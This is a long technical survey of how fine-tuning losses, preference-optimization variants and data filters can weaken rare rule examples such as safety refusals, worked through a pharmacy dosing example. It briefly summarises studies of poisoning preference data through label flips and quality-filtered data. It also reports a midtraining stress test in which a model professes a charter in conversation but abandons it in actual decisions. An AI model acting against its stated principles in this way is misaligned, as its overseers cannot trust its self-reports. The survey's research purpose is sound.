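A target token can have a low probability because the model gives many tokens similar probabilities, or because it gives nearly all the probability to a different token. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that only the second kind of target, which they call a confident conflict, does serious damage. In one of their examples, the training text has "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball".

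They measure certainty by entropy, which is low when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

H = −(sum over tokens v of P(v) log P(v))

In a first test, they ignored target tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. The model then lost hardly any of its general ability. Their full method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), reduces the weight gradually:

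loss of a token = −[H / ln 20] × log p

For speed, the program calculates H from only the 20 most likely tokens. H is then at most ln 20, or about 3.0, so the multiplier lies between 0 and 1.

Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 19,000 mathematics problems and also tested its general knowledge, ability to follow instructions and understanding of Chinese pronouns.

| Method | Mathematics | General ability |
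|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| DFT | 63.5 | 78.1 |
| EAFT | 69.3 | 80.1 |

EAFT lost 1.0 point of general ability, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 4.6, and the two were about equally good at mathematics. Most of the 4.6-point loss came from the pronoun test, where the score fell from 85.2 to 74.5. EAFT also lost less than ordinary fine-tuning in separate experiments on medicine (1.6 points against 4.8) and the use of software tools (3.6 against 6.3).

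The gradual weighting mattered. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy outright, the mathematics score fell to 65.60, below that of the original model. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs for the new task. However, the mask also removed tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, so the test doesn't quite isolate the effect of removing the conflicts.

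Diao and colleagues designed EAFT to add abilities without erasing old ones. They advise against using it when training is meant to override a prior belief, a limitation that applies directly to constraint examples. If a developer wants to correct an outdated fact, or teach the model that "the sky is green", EAFT would treat the necessary updates as conflicts and suppress them. It can also preserve the original model's confident mistakes.

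Research on wrong labels also uses the model's confident disagreement with a label as a signal. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts models that match pictures with text. Its loss applies softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. As the model's probability for a different class approaches 1, the gradient from the given label approaches zero. The paper treats confident disagreement as a probable labelling error, while Diao and colleagues treat it as a threat to existing knowledge. Both methods give little weight to such a label, even when someone chose it deliberately to contradict the model.

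### Attempts to keep some weight on unlikely tokens

Under DFT, a token that starts unlikely can become even less likely. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the older model LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and sorted the target tokens of 64 other examples into five groups by their starting probability. The groups with the highest starting probabilities rose to near certainty, while the lowest fell towards zero. An unlikely token gets a small weight, so its probability falls as other tokens gain probability, and its weight shrinks further. PriFT breaks this loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. A token that starts at 2% keeps a multiplier of 0.02 throughout training. A variant uses the token's rank among the alternatives to set a different fixed multiplier.

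*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps DFT's weights and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. LLaMA-2-7B scored 31.4% before training on 10,000 medical questions. It scored 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.2% after DFT and 42.0% after the anchored method. The penalty stops the model from drifting, but it doesn't restore any weight to unlikely tokens. If the original model would recommend a dose for a small child, the penalty pulls the model back towards that answer.

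TALR, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compare, sets a minimum for the multiplier, so an unlikely token always keeps some influence. How much depends on the minimum the developer chooses.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, found that unlikely tokens in biomedical texts often come in long runs. In these runs, 60.9% of the unlikely tokens belonged to names of genes, drugs and other biomedical entities, compared with 12.5% of scattered unlikely tokens. Balanced Fine-Tuning therefore divides a token's probability by the average probability in a window of up to 256 tokens around it. A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a multiplier of 0.50 if the average is 0.20, but only 0.115 if the average is 0.87. A further factor gives more weight to replies that contain a difficult stretch. In a test of predicting how chemicals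 affect cancer cells, a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.70 with this method, 0.56 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.49 with DFT.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, object that existing methods "often suppress precisely the novel behaviors the base model has yet to learn". Their own multiplier is

p × (log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p)))

or zero where this would be negative. The value 0.93 is close to the average probability that the models they tested give to tokens in their own correct answers. The multiplier is largest for tokens with a probability slightly above one half. At p = 0.02 it is 0.13, more than six times DFT's, but it still approaches zero as the probability does.

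### A refusal, token by token

Suppose that dosing replies in the pharmacy data start with "Give", and refusals start with "I can't recommend a dose". For a question about a child of 14 months, the model gives "Give" a probability of 97%, "I" 2% and one other word 1%. The first word of the refusal is then a confident conflict, and because the entropy is 0.15, the multiplier in EAFT is 0.05.

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the target tokens before it, so a refusal is much less surprising after "I". Suppose "can't" has a probability of 25%, "recommend" has 50%, and "a" and "dose" have 99% each. The table shows each token's weight, which is the method's multiplier times 1 − p. The weights for Balanced Fine-Tuning use only these five tokens as the window and leave out the factor for whole replies.

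| Target token | Probability | Log loss | DFT | EAFT | Balanced | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| can't | 25% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| recommend | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| a | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| dose | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Share of the total on "I" | | 44% | 4% | 10% | 4% | 9% |

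When a customer asks the question, the model has to generate the first word of the answer itself. 97 times out of 100, it generates "Give" and goes on to recommend a dose. Starting with "I", the first word of the refusal, could prevent this, and the log loss gives that word more weight than any other in the refusal. The other four methods mostly train the model to continue a refusal that it rarely starts.

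If "Give" and "I" are the only candidates for the first word and no other dialogue interferes, we calculate that raising the probability of "I" from 2% to 50% takes about 5 units of training time with the log loss, 57 with DFT and 48 with EAFT. These are the same units used earlier for a single refusal. Part of EAFT's delay comes from its smaller steps overall, which a higher learning rate would offset.

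Balanced Fine-Tuning also multiplies the loss for each whole reply by a factor of 1 minus the reply's lowest local average, which helps the refusal somewhat. The refusal's five tokens shown above have an average of 0.55, so its factor is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for a routine dosing reply that averages 0.95. An annotation error with the same average as the refusal would benefit equally.

A developer could start both kinds of reply with the same words, such as "For a child of 14 months", but the conflict would then move to the first word where the replies differ. Safety researchers sometimes move it deliberately. One technique in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) puts a short agreeable phrase before the refusal, which also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. The paper uses the ordinary log loss for this training.

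### What the model would settle on

The time estimates ignore the thousands of dialogues that start with "Give". Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, calculated where the weighted losses lead if every training step reaches its ideal result. With DFT, a token's probability after k steps is proportional to

starting probability × (share of the token in the data)^k

As k grows, the most common token takes all the probability. With frozen weights, as in the simplest form of PriFT, a token's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times its share in the data.

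The result for the pharmacy depends on which questions the model doesn't yet tell apart. In the table, "I" starts at 2% and "Give" at 98%, and the first column gives the share of refusals among those questions.

| Refusals in the group | Log loss | DFT | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 3% |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Like the linear loss in the earlier calculation, DFT settles on whichever answer is more common in the group, although this may take a very long time. Frozen weights remove the self-reinforcing loop but keep the original model's bias, so refusals would have to outnumber doses in the group by 49 to 1 for the model to refuse half the time. A few wrongly labelled doses for small children could therefore do far more harm with frozen weights than with the log loss.

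### How far this inference goes

No published study appears to have used DFT, EAFT or the later variants to train a model to refuse requests, or to follow any other deliberate rule, and then measured whether the model followed the rule. The prediction that these losses would weaken the pharmacy's refusals is therefore untested. It rests on the losses' formulas, the limitation that Diao and colleagues describe, and the poor results for unfamiliar puzzles and facts.

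The puzzles are an imperfect comparison because the model had to learn an entirely new skill from them, while a refusal uses words and sentences it already knows. Many chat models also decline some medical questions before any further training. If "I" started with a probability of 30% instead of 2%, its weight under DFT would be 0.21, about ten times as high, and the model would probably learn the rule much sooner.

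A developer can measure this starting probability. Li and colleagues recommend checking the model's probabilities before choosing a loss, but an average over the whole dataset would mislead the pharmacy developer. If ordinary replies average 0.90 and refusals 0.55, the 20 refusals lower the overall average by less than 0.001, and the high average would suggest a prior-leaning loss. The developer would have to check the refusals separately, especially at the token where they begin to differ from a dosing reply.

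Some safety researchers give more weight to the decisive tokens. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the few tokens that express a refusal decide whether the whole reply is safe. Its method increases a token's weight when a teacher model is confident of the token but the model in training gives it a low probability. This is almost the reverse of DFT, and it depends on the teacher being right. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) addresses a related problem in models that check messages for harmful content. These models output a long explanation and a short safety label, so the explanation dominates when the loss is averaged over all tokens. The paper averages the loss within each part and adds the two averages, so the label's influence no longer depends on its length.

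### Protecting rules the model has already learned

These losses can also protect a rule that the model has already learned. Suppose the model has learned to refuse questions about small children firmly, giving "I" a probability of 97% as the first word and "Give" 2%. If a later dataset contains 20 answers that mistakenly give a dose for such children, the first word of each gets a weight of 0.02 with DFT and 0.05 with EAFT, the same as the refusals had before. A developer might therefore teach the refusals with the log loss first and use a prior-leaning loss for later data.

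This is also an inference, since Diao and colleagues' general-ability tests did not measure refusals. The protection also applies only to examples that directly contradict what the model has learned. A correct dose for a four-year-old doesn't, so DFT gives its likely tokens their usual weight. If the model doesn't distinguish well between the two age groups, thousands of such replies could still weaken the refusals.

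*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects earlier safety training more selectively than EAFT does. It identifies the tokens that matter most for safe replies and adds a penalty when later fine-tuning changes their probabilities. The model can still learn other new material normally, even when that material contradicts a confident prediction. EAFT gives every confident prediction the same protection, including those based on an outdated rule. If pharmacists later approved a paracetamol dose for babies over three months, EAFT would give less weight to the examples meant to teach the change.

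## Preference training and data filters that drop difficult or minority examples

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target reply per question. Developers often follow it with preference training, in which each example contains two replies and a label that marks one of them as better. Suppose the pharmacy developer turns each of the 10,000 dialogues into a pair of replies, one that gives a dose and one that refuses. In 9,880 pairs, the label correctly marks the dose as better. In the 20 pairs about children under two, it marks the refusal as better. In the other 100, the dose was the better reply, but an annotator clicked on the refusal.

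This format makes the rule look even more like an error. The mistakes in the original dialogues took many forms, but in these pairs, every mistake on an ordinary question has a refusal labeled as better than a dose, and the rule's examples are labeled the same way. Only the child's age distinguishes the 20 intended labels from the 100 wrong ones.

### How direct preference optimization works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference training, compares the model with a frozen copy made before this stage. For each pair, the training program calculates a margin:

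margin = β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))]

P is the probability that the model gives to a whole reply, P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the same reply, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The margin is positive if training has made the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one. The model's estimate that the label is right is q = 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). The loss is −log q, and the pair's weight, meaning the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, is 1 − q.

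Before the first update, the model and the copy are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. A refusal pair therefore starts with the same weight as any other pair, even if the model gives the refusal a very low probability, which was not the case in fine-tuning. As the model learns from the ordinary pairs to prefer doses to refusals, q falls for the 20 refusal pairs. At q = 0.05, a refusal pair has a weight of 0.95, while an ordinary pair at q = 0.95 has a weight of 0.05. Like the log loss, ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, whether those labels reflect rules or mistakes.

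Randomly flipped preference labels don't always do much damage. Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that, under assumptions about how the model represents the data, the error stays near zero despite many flipped labels if the two kinds of example are well separated and the dataset is large. With less separation, the model needs far more data. Flipped labels may be common. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF, a popular human preference dataset from Anthropic, is inconsistent.

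### Assuming a share of reversed labels

Two early remedies require the developer to estimate c, the share of labels that are the wrong way round. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each label as only probably right:

smoothed loss = −(1 − c) log q − c log(1 − q)

The debiased loss, proposed by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

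debiased loss = [−(1 − c) log q + c log(1 − q)] / (1 − 2c)

If labels flip randomly at exactly rate c, this loss, averaged over the flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

Differentiating the loss gives each pair a weight of 1 − q − c for label smoothing and 1 − q + c/(1 − 2c) for the debiased loss. Each method shifts every pair's weight by a constant, however surprising the pair is. With c = 10%, smoothing lowers the weight by 0.1 and debiasing raises it by 0.125.

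They can still affect the rule while the model cannot distinguish the children it covers from slightly older ones. Suppose the model assigns the whole group a single probability q that a refusal beats a dose, and a share f of the group's labels mark the refusal as better. With ordinary DPO, q settles at f. With label smoothing, it settles at f + c(1 − 2f), and with the debiased loss at (f − c)/(1 − 2c), or at the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value is outside the range. The table uses c = 10%.

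| Labels in the group that prefer the refusal | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | Debiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 58% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Label smoothing makes the model's preference between two responses more even, which slightly favours a rare rule. The debiased loss treats the first 10% of dissenting labels as errors, so the model doesn't learn a rule that makes up less than 10% of a group.

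An accurate estimate of the error rate avoids this. Across all the pharmacy pairs, 1.2% of the labels prefer a refusal. If c is set to the true error rate of 1%, the debiased loss settles at about 0.2%, the share of intended refusals. But a developer who counts every label that disagrees with the majority as a mistake would set c to 1.2%, and the loss would settle at zero.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the estimate by using losses for which the penalties for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant. One example is 1 − q, the counterpart of the linear loss in classification. They prove that flips don't change which model has the lowest average loss, as long as the error rates are below one half and don't depend on the pair. In a mixed group, however, minimizing 1 − q favors the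 majority label, as minimizing the linear loss does.

### Discounting or reversing the pairs that disagree

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under DPO and several of its variants, including both methods with an assumed flip rate, a flipped pair keeps some influence however strongly the model disagrees with it. Their own method, Hölder-DPO, removes that influence in the limit, much as Tukey's biweight ignores extreme readings. A flipped pair's influence is proportional to

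q^γ (1 − q)

where γ is a positive setting. This is the weight from Zhang and Sabuncu's family of losses, with q in place of the target's probability. With γ = 1, a refusal pair at q = 0.05 has a weight of 0.0475, a twentieth of its weight under ordinary DPO.

Hölder-DPO also uses low values of q to find mislabelled pairs. When Fujisawa and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's collection, they found substantial noise, and removing the flagged pairs improved the results of several training methods. The detection relies on a correct model assigning very low probability to reversed labels, but a model that hasn't learned the rule also assigns low probability to the intended refusals.

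Another method can train on the opposite of the rule. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. The program trains on a pair as usual at 1, ignores it at 0.5, and reverses its label at 0. It first runs ordinary DPO and divides each margin by a measure of how widely the margins vary. It then lowers the reliability of pairs that the model clearly contradicts, trains again with the new values, and repeats the process. The penalty for lowering a pair's reliability levels off, so it stays limited even for a complete reversal.

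Suppose a refusal pair's scaled margin stays at −3. Suppose also, using two invented settings, that the program starts lowering a pair's reliability when its margin is below −1, and that the penalty levels off at a reliability of 0.5. The update formula gives reliabilities of 0.67, 0.44 and 0 in three successive rounds. From then on, the pair trains the model to prefer giving a dose to a child of 14 months.

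Luo and colleagues also calculate how much can be learned from a single label. If correct and reversed labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows the true margin will misjudge a label with probability 1/(1 + e^|margin|). At a margin of 3, this is 4.7%. To classify all 10,000 labels correctly, the margins would have to be larger than about log 10,000, or 9.2. These figures assume that the true margin is known. In the pharmacy example, the estimated margin is wrong because the model has learned the majority pattern and not the exception.

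The guarantee for the full method holds for almost any pattern of flipped labels, but it requires a simple linear model and a first round of training that already points in the right direction. In experiments with a language model, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It was higher than that of ordinary DPO with the original labels, perhaps because those labels also contained mistakes.

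*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead removes the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if reversed. Each pair's score depends on how much the two replies differ in the model's internal features, not on which reply the annotator preferred. Every pharmacy pair compares a dose with a refusal, so the 20 rule pairs would probably not stand out. They might if most other pairs compared two similarly worded doses.

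Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) observe in *Learning Where It Matters* that a pair with a small margin may be either a useful hard example or noise. Their method nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, and gives less weight to the pairs whose own margins drop most. Their approximation implies that a pair that pushes the model in the opposite direction from the rest of the batch could gain margin from this nudge and keep its weight, which would help the refusals. But in their experiments, deliberately corrupted pairs tended to have the largest drops, so the approximation alone doesn't predict what would happen to a rule.

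### When noise tolerance makes a model safer

Noise tolerance can protect safety when most labels in a dataset mark the safer reply as preferred. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) randomly reversed some of the labels in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's collection, then trained models on it. They used a separate model to estimate what share of the trained models' replies were safe.

| Labels reversed | Safe replies with ordinary DPO | Safe replies with PORT |
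|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 53% |

PORT compares the two replies token by token and gives less weight to positions where the rejected reply's token is much more probable than the preferred reply's. The reduction is mild with the settings used in the experiments, where the multiplier never falls below 74% of its value for two equally probable tokens. If the preferred reply is a refusal that starts with an unlikely "I" and the rejected reply starts with a likely "Give", the first word would keep at least 74% of that weight, far more than under the prior-leaning losses for fine-tuning.

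For random flips, Zhu and colleagues can prove a benefit only later in training, once the model separates most of the correct pairs. At the start, giving less weight to a pair removes more good information than noise. In a small test with 128 pairs, ordinary DPO learned all of them at about the same speed, but PORT was much slower on the 64 that the initial model had barely separated. Those pairs were difficult even when their labels were right, since a reward model, which scores the quality of replies, agreed with the correct labels on only 59.4% of them, compared with 82.8% of the others.

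These results support noise tolerance when safety is the majority pattern and the errors are scattered, but the pharmacy's safety rule is the minority pattern. Methods built for random errors can also fail when the errors share a pattern. When Cho and colleagues reversed labels according to the length of the replies, a robust variant called Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

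### Training on the easier half

Selective DPO removes difficult pairs even if their labels are correct. In Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, the method has three steps:

1. Split the dataset randomly in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and repeat this with two more random splits. This produces six models.
2. Calculate each pair's average loss under the three models that did not train on it.
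3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses and train the final model on them, from the easiest to the hardest.

The measure is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, which used four models and different samples of the data. The models learned the pairs in a similar order each time, and held-out loss correlated with this order at about 0.93.

For the main comparison, the filter kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences between replies to general instructions. AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, measured how often a judge preferred the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. GSM8K tested the models on school mathematics problems.

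| Model and test | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, win rate | 6.2% | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 4.6% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The paper reports a gain in win rate of 9 to 16 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from length, because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. Corrected for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since training on the easy ones in random order worked about as well.

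Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs lowered performance because they were mislabelled. They used a smaller dataset of about 7,000 carefully chosen pairs and reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, but this did not prevent the drop in performance. Reversing a whole group corrects the wrong labels but spoils the right ones, so it should help only if most of the labels are wrong. The result therefore suggests that many of these labels were right, though some could still have been errors. On UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that contradicted a reward model's scores raised the win rate by less than one point.

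Examples from the smaller dataset support this mixed picture. Around the point where performance began to decline, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating from Japanese into Filipino. At the hardest end of the ranking, several labels looked wrong. In one pair, the annotator had preferred a gushing reply that never answered the question to a plain "Yes". Annotators had rejected replies in a similar style in the easiest pairs, so the hardest examples contradicted a common pattern, as a constraint example does.

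Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. The best share of the smaller dataset to keep was about 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. These percentages are uncertain because they estimated each one by fitting a curve to the scores of ten runs, but the trend suggests that a larger model can use more of the difficult pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs than when it used its own ranking. A developer who filters with a small model to save money may therefore discard pairs that the final model could have learned.

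In the pharmacy example, even the 14-billion-parameter setting would drop 1,900 pairs. If the 20 refusal pairs and 100 errors have the highest losses, it would drop all of them. As with RHO-LOSS, the refusals could be kept if the scoring models had learned the rule from the other half of the data. This is far from certain, because those models see each pair only once.

A general helpfulness test such as AlpacaEval would not reveal the loss, because hardly any of its prompts would involve the rule. For example, filtering more than doubled Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate compared with ordinary DPO but halved its mathematics score. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter removing difficult mathematical examples and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style instead of the format the test requires. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the mathematics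 score to 28.6%.

### Treating disagreement as an error

People can also disagree about which reply is better without anyone having made a mistake. In *When Preferences Diverge*, a study of image generators, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the labels that conflict with majority taste into annotation errors and "valid but niche preferences", and give both kinds less weight. In one example, they showed 25 people two pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat". Eighteen preferred the left picture and seven the right one. The dataset marks the right one as better, so its label counts as a minority label although more than a quarter of the people agreed with it.

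Zhang and colleagues' method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the current model with averaged versions of the model from earlier in training. It scores each preference pair by multiplying how far these versions' predictions are from the label on average by how much the predictions vary. Pairs with higher scores get less weight. To test the score, they reversed 20% of the labels in a large image dataset and found that the reversed pairs were more common at higher scores. The score can therefore detect mistakes, but the test had no separate group of known niche preferences, so it cannot show that suppressing them is harmless.

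Because the score is a product, it is near zero for a pair whose label all versions of the model reject firmly and equally, so that pair keeps almost its full weight. The pharmacy refusals might keep their weight this way early on, but they would lose it when the model began to learn the rule and its judgements started to change.

Majority voting removes minority judgements before training starts. Suppose 20% of potential raters belong to a group whose members all consider a certain reply unsafe, and everyone else considers it safe. With five randomly chosen raters, the majority label is "unsafe" about 6% of the time. With 25 raters, this falls to about 0.04%. Adding raters makes the label more consistent, but also makes the group's judgement less likely to appear in the data.

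In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz found that combining labels can represent the views of some groups of annotators less well than those of others. Some researchers therefore keep the individual ratings. DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, includes 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by more than 100 people, and gives the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Developers can see from these data which groups disagree and by how much, which a single majority label would hide.

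The minority view can also be the expert one. If one pharmacist and four people without medical training vote on replies to a dosing question about a 14-month-old, the four may well prefer the reply that gives a dose. The dataset then labels that reply as better and doesn't keep the pharmacist's vote, so no choice of loss function can recover the rule from the label.

### Filters that run before training

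Before training, many developers remove examples that look odd or score poorly. A common measure of oddness is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability, on average, to a text's tokens. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses perplexity in a method for keeping a model safe during later fine-tuning. The model writes and answers its own safety-related questions, and the developer mixes these examples into the new training data, where they make up 10% of the total.

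Before mixing, the program removes near-duplicates, off-topic questions and questions with very high or very low perplexity. Another model then checks the answers for unsafe content. Fang and colleagues compared excluding the unsafe examples with rewriting their answers as refusals. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies after fine-tuning on five ordinary tasks.

| Treatment of the safety examples | Llama-3 | OLMo-2 |
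|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 5.91% | 0.55% |
| Perplexity filter only | 5.72% | 0.54% |
| All three question filters | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Question filters, unsafe answers excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Question filters, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58% | 0.50% |

The question filters made little difference. For Llama-3, rewriting the unsafe answers worked far better than excluding them. Fang and colleagues explain that the questions with unsafe answers lie at the boundary of what the model recognises as unsafe, so it learns something new from them, whereas it already refuses the easier questions. OLMo-2 was much safer to begin with and had little room to improve.

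The comparison changes the mix of examples as well as the answers. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, but after rewriting them, Fang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of difficult and easy examples where they had enough. Some of the improvement may come from training the model on a much larger number of difficult cases. Either way, a filter that excluded these cases would have removed the most useful part of the safety data.

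Adding unchecked safety data can be worse than adding none. When Fang and colleagues mixed in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, instead of their own examples, Llama-3 gave unsafe replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% with no added safety data. They blame noisy or poor examples for the increase.

A perplexity filter's effect also depends on which text it measures. The pharmacy's refusals respond to ordinary questions, so a filter that measures the questions would probably keep these examples. With a filter that measures the replies, given the questions, the refusals would have high perplexity for the same reason that they have high loss.

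Quality filters score and rank examples on traits such as clear writing or educational value. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such filters remove many openly harmful examples, but that training on the high-scoring ones that remain can still make a model less safe. A quality score is therefore a poor guide to an example's effect on safety. A short refusal might also score badly because it contains little information.

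### What published training recipes reveal

Some published training recipes include filters that could affect refusals. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes limiting the share of examples with overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", to make the model sound less apologetic. Many refusals start with these phrases. Meta also used a reward model and a language model to select high-quality examples. For preference training, it kept only pairs in which annotators considered one reply clearly better. This filter could remove examples of a rule if annotators thought refusing was only slightly better than giving the dose.

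UltraChat-200k, a public fine-tuning dataset, has a narrower filter. Its creators removed dialogues in which the assistant says it has no emotions or opinions, because such statements often appeared in reply to purely factual questions. Gao and colleagues started with models trained on this dataset. This filter would not match "I can't recommend a dose", but a broader list of stock phrases could.

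Outsiders usually lack the data to count how many refusals such filters remove, or to check whether a developer exempted safety examples from them. Fang and colleagues note that companies rarely release their safety training data, even for models that anyone can download. Of the four model families they tested, only OLMo-2 came with its training data, so they could not compare their examples with the originals for the other three.

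## When a handful of examples decided the behaviour

Filters like these matter only if the few examples they remove would have changed the model. With ordinary training, a few examples often do. In one experiment, 164 examples among thousands reversed a language model's choices, and in another, a single example restored a model's refusals. These results are the strongest evidence against the worry that models will fail to learn a rare rule. Any explanation of them must also account for the earlier experiments, in which rare examples had almost no effect.

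### A charter for dispatching ships

Midtraining means training a model on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. Some developers use it to teach principles that they hope the model will apply in situations no fine-tuning example covers. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such principles survive fine-tuning.

They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages under a written charter. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three voyages that week and holds any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties. None of the charter's rules involve cost, whereas a clerk that only maximised profit would hire the cheapest crew.

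Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on memos, audit reports and other documents about clerks who follow the charter. They trained a second copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control copy on unrelated text. The charter and profit documents each came to 190 million tokens, counting repeats. All three copies then received general instruction training, followed by supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 dispatch examples. The target answer was usually a single line naming the crew, and in every example the charter and the profit motive led to the same crew.

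In other runs, the two policies disagreed in 164 of these examples (2%), and the clerk followed one of the policies. The table shows how often each copy then chose the charter's crew in new cases where the policies disagreed.

| Documents before fine-tuning | All examples fit both policies | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
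| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

So 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. Even with a billion tokens of documents, the model followed the charter only 17% of the time after the same 164 examples. In two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 27 and 12 billion parameters, the rate fell from 75% to 5% and from 65% to 9%. The reversal was less complete in the other direction. In the copy trained on profit documents, 164 charter examples cut profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%, still more than the 38% of choices that followed the charter.

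The change did not show in the model's conversation. Baines and colleagues quizzed both versions of the charter-trained model on the charter's clauses, asked how they would pick a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between a fairness rule and a cheaper option. The version with 2% profit-seeking examples knew the charter as well as the other and endorsed following rules about as often. But in actual assignments, it abandoned the charter more readily as the charter's choice of crew became more expensive.

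Most of these figures each come from a single training run. The task is also much simpler than a pharmacy conversation, since the answer is usually just one crew's name.

### Why 164 examples were enough

The other 8,028 examples fit both policies equally well, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either. Suppose a learner considers only these two policies and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter. It assumes that 5% of answers are mistakes, whichever policy is right. An example in which the clerk hires the cheapest crew against the charter is then 19 times as likely under the profit policy (95% against 5%). Two such examples change the odds to 40 to 1 in favour of profit.

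Training a neural network with the log loss has a similar effect, although the network doesn't calculate odds like this. Once the model can name the right crew in the ambiguous examples, the loss on those examples is low under either policy, so they hardly change the parameters. The 164 examples keep changing them strongly until the model fits those examples too.

The smallest model Baines and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, is an exception. After training on unrelated text, it followed the charter 9% of the time when all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous and 11% when 2% of them (164 examples) favoured the charter. It reached 96% when every example favoured the charter, so it could learn the charter from examples, but 164 were too few. When it was instead trained on charter documents before fine-tuning, the same 2% raised its rate from 12% to 26%. The charter is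 a more complicated policy than hiring the cheapest crew, and a small model probably needs more examples to learn the difference.

### Rules that the examples never demonstrated

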